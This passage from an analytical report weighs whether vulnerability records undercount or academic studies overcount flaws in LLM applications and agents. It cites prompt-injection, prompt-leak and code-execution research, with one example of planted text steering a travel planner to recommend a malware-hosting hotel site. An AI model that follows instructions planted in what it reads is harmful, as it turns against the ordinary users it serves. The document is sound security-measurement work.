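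LLMSmith provides rare but limited evidence of how often flaws are recorded. Of the 20 framework flaws it lists, someone else had already found and obtained a CVE for one (5%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 24%). This figure could be too low if the team skipped flaws it already knew about, and three of the 20 didn't need the model to act. By the time the paper appeared, at least 11 more CVEs had been issued for these same flaws because the team had looked for them and reported them.

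Most of these flaws in open-source software received a CVE number once someone found and reported them, which suggests that finding and reporting them is the main obstacle. Hosted products are different. Guan's attacks on three vendors' coding agents earned three bounties but no CVEs, at least at first. It is therefore too simple to assume that all model-mediated flaws are equally likely to be recorded.

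### Do the records undercount model-mediated flaws?

Shifat and colleagues found no system prompt leaks among the 100 advisories they studied, but they warn that this may reflect what people report rather than an absence of risk.

OWASP's 2026 results suggest one way undercounting can happen. According to Infosecurity Magazine, practitioners' views closely matched recorded incidents for sensitive information disclosure, but not for prompt injection. A general reluctance to report AI incidents would have lowered both counts, so a more likely explanation is that incident reports have to mention an outcome such as leaked data but can leave out a method such as prompt injection. Google's CVE for Gemini CLI, for example, left out the prompt injection part of the problem.

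However, undercounting can't explain the low rates in studies that didn't use vulnerability records. TaintP2X flagged 1.6% of repositories by analyzing their code, and the ClawHub census confirmed vulnerable code in 0.7% of skills. Disclosure rules affected neither search. Both looked for a dangerous function that an attacker could reach, which is much rarer than a chatbot that can be manipulated through prompts. TaintP2X also missed some flaws, but correcting for its known errors barely changes the result.

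The undercounting argument also requires that model-mediated flaws go unrecorded more often than conventional ones. Vendors fix conventional flaws silently too, and hosted services have conventional flaws that never get a CVE. If both types were equally underrecorded, the total count would be too low but the model-mediated share would be correct.

### Do academic tests overcount trivial flaws?

The opposite explanation is that many of the vulnerabilities counted in academic studies don't matter much. This accounts for a large part of the highest rates. Vendors confirmed vulnerabilities in only ten of the 31 applications that HouYi attacked successfully. Nearly 89% of the chatbots on six platforms leaked their prompts, but only about 1.4% revealed access secrets. Half of the agent skills that SkillScan flagged had only low-severity problems. Vulnerability databases aren't meant to include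 most of these cases.

An attack can be harmful even when the model's usage policy permits the task. In Cui and colleagues' opening example, an attacker's planted text makes a travel planner recommend a hotel whose website is a virus. A model is unlikely to refuse to recommend a hotel, and the victim is an ordinary user. Counting only prohibited tasks would exclude some of the most practical attacks.

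Triviality doesn't explain the code execution results either, because the databases were missing severe flaws as well as trivial ones. LLMSmith's team ran commands on 16 live applications, and AgentFuzz's researchers exploited all 34 of the new flaws they reported in popular agents. These flaws are serious by any ordinary standard, and they were absent from the public records until researchers reported them.

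Overcounting therefore best explains the gap between chatbot tests and public records, while undercounting best explains why serious flaws in agents and frameworks were missing from those records until someone searched for them.

A fair test would start with one random sample of applications and a definition of serious harm agreed in advance. Researchers would attack the applications, report the flaws they found, and check a year later which ones had public records. They would also need to check which flaws had records before the study began, since their own reports would change the outcome.

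He et al. reported 40 of the 101 paths that TaintP2X found. They left out the other 61 partly because existing advisories or documentation already covered some of them. If none of the 40 reported paths had an advisory, at most about 60% of the 101 did. The paper doesn't give the exact number, though He et al. may have it. Publishing it, along with which paths were real flaws, would give a direct estimate of how often this kind of flaw gets a public record.
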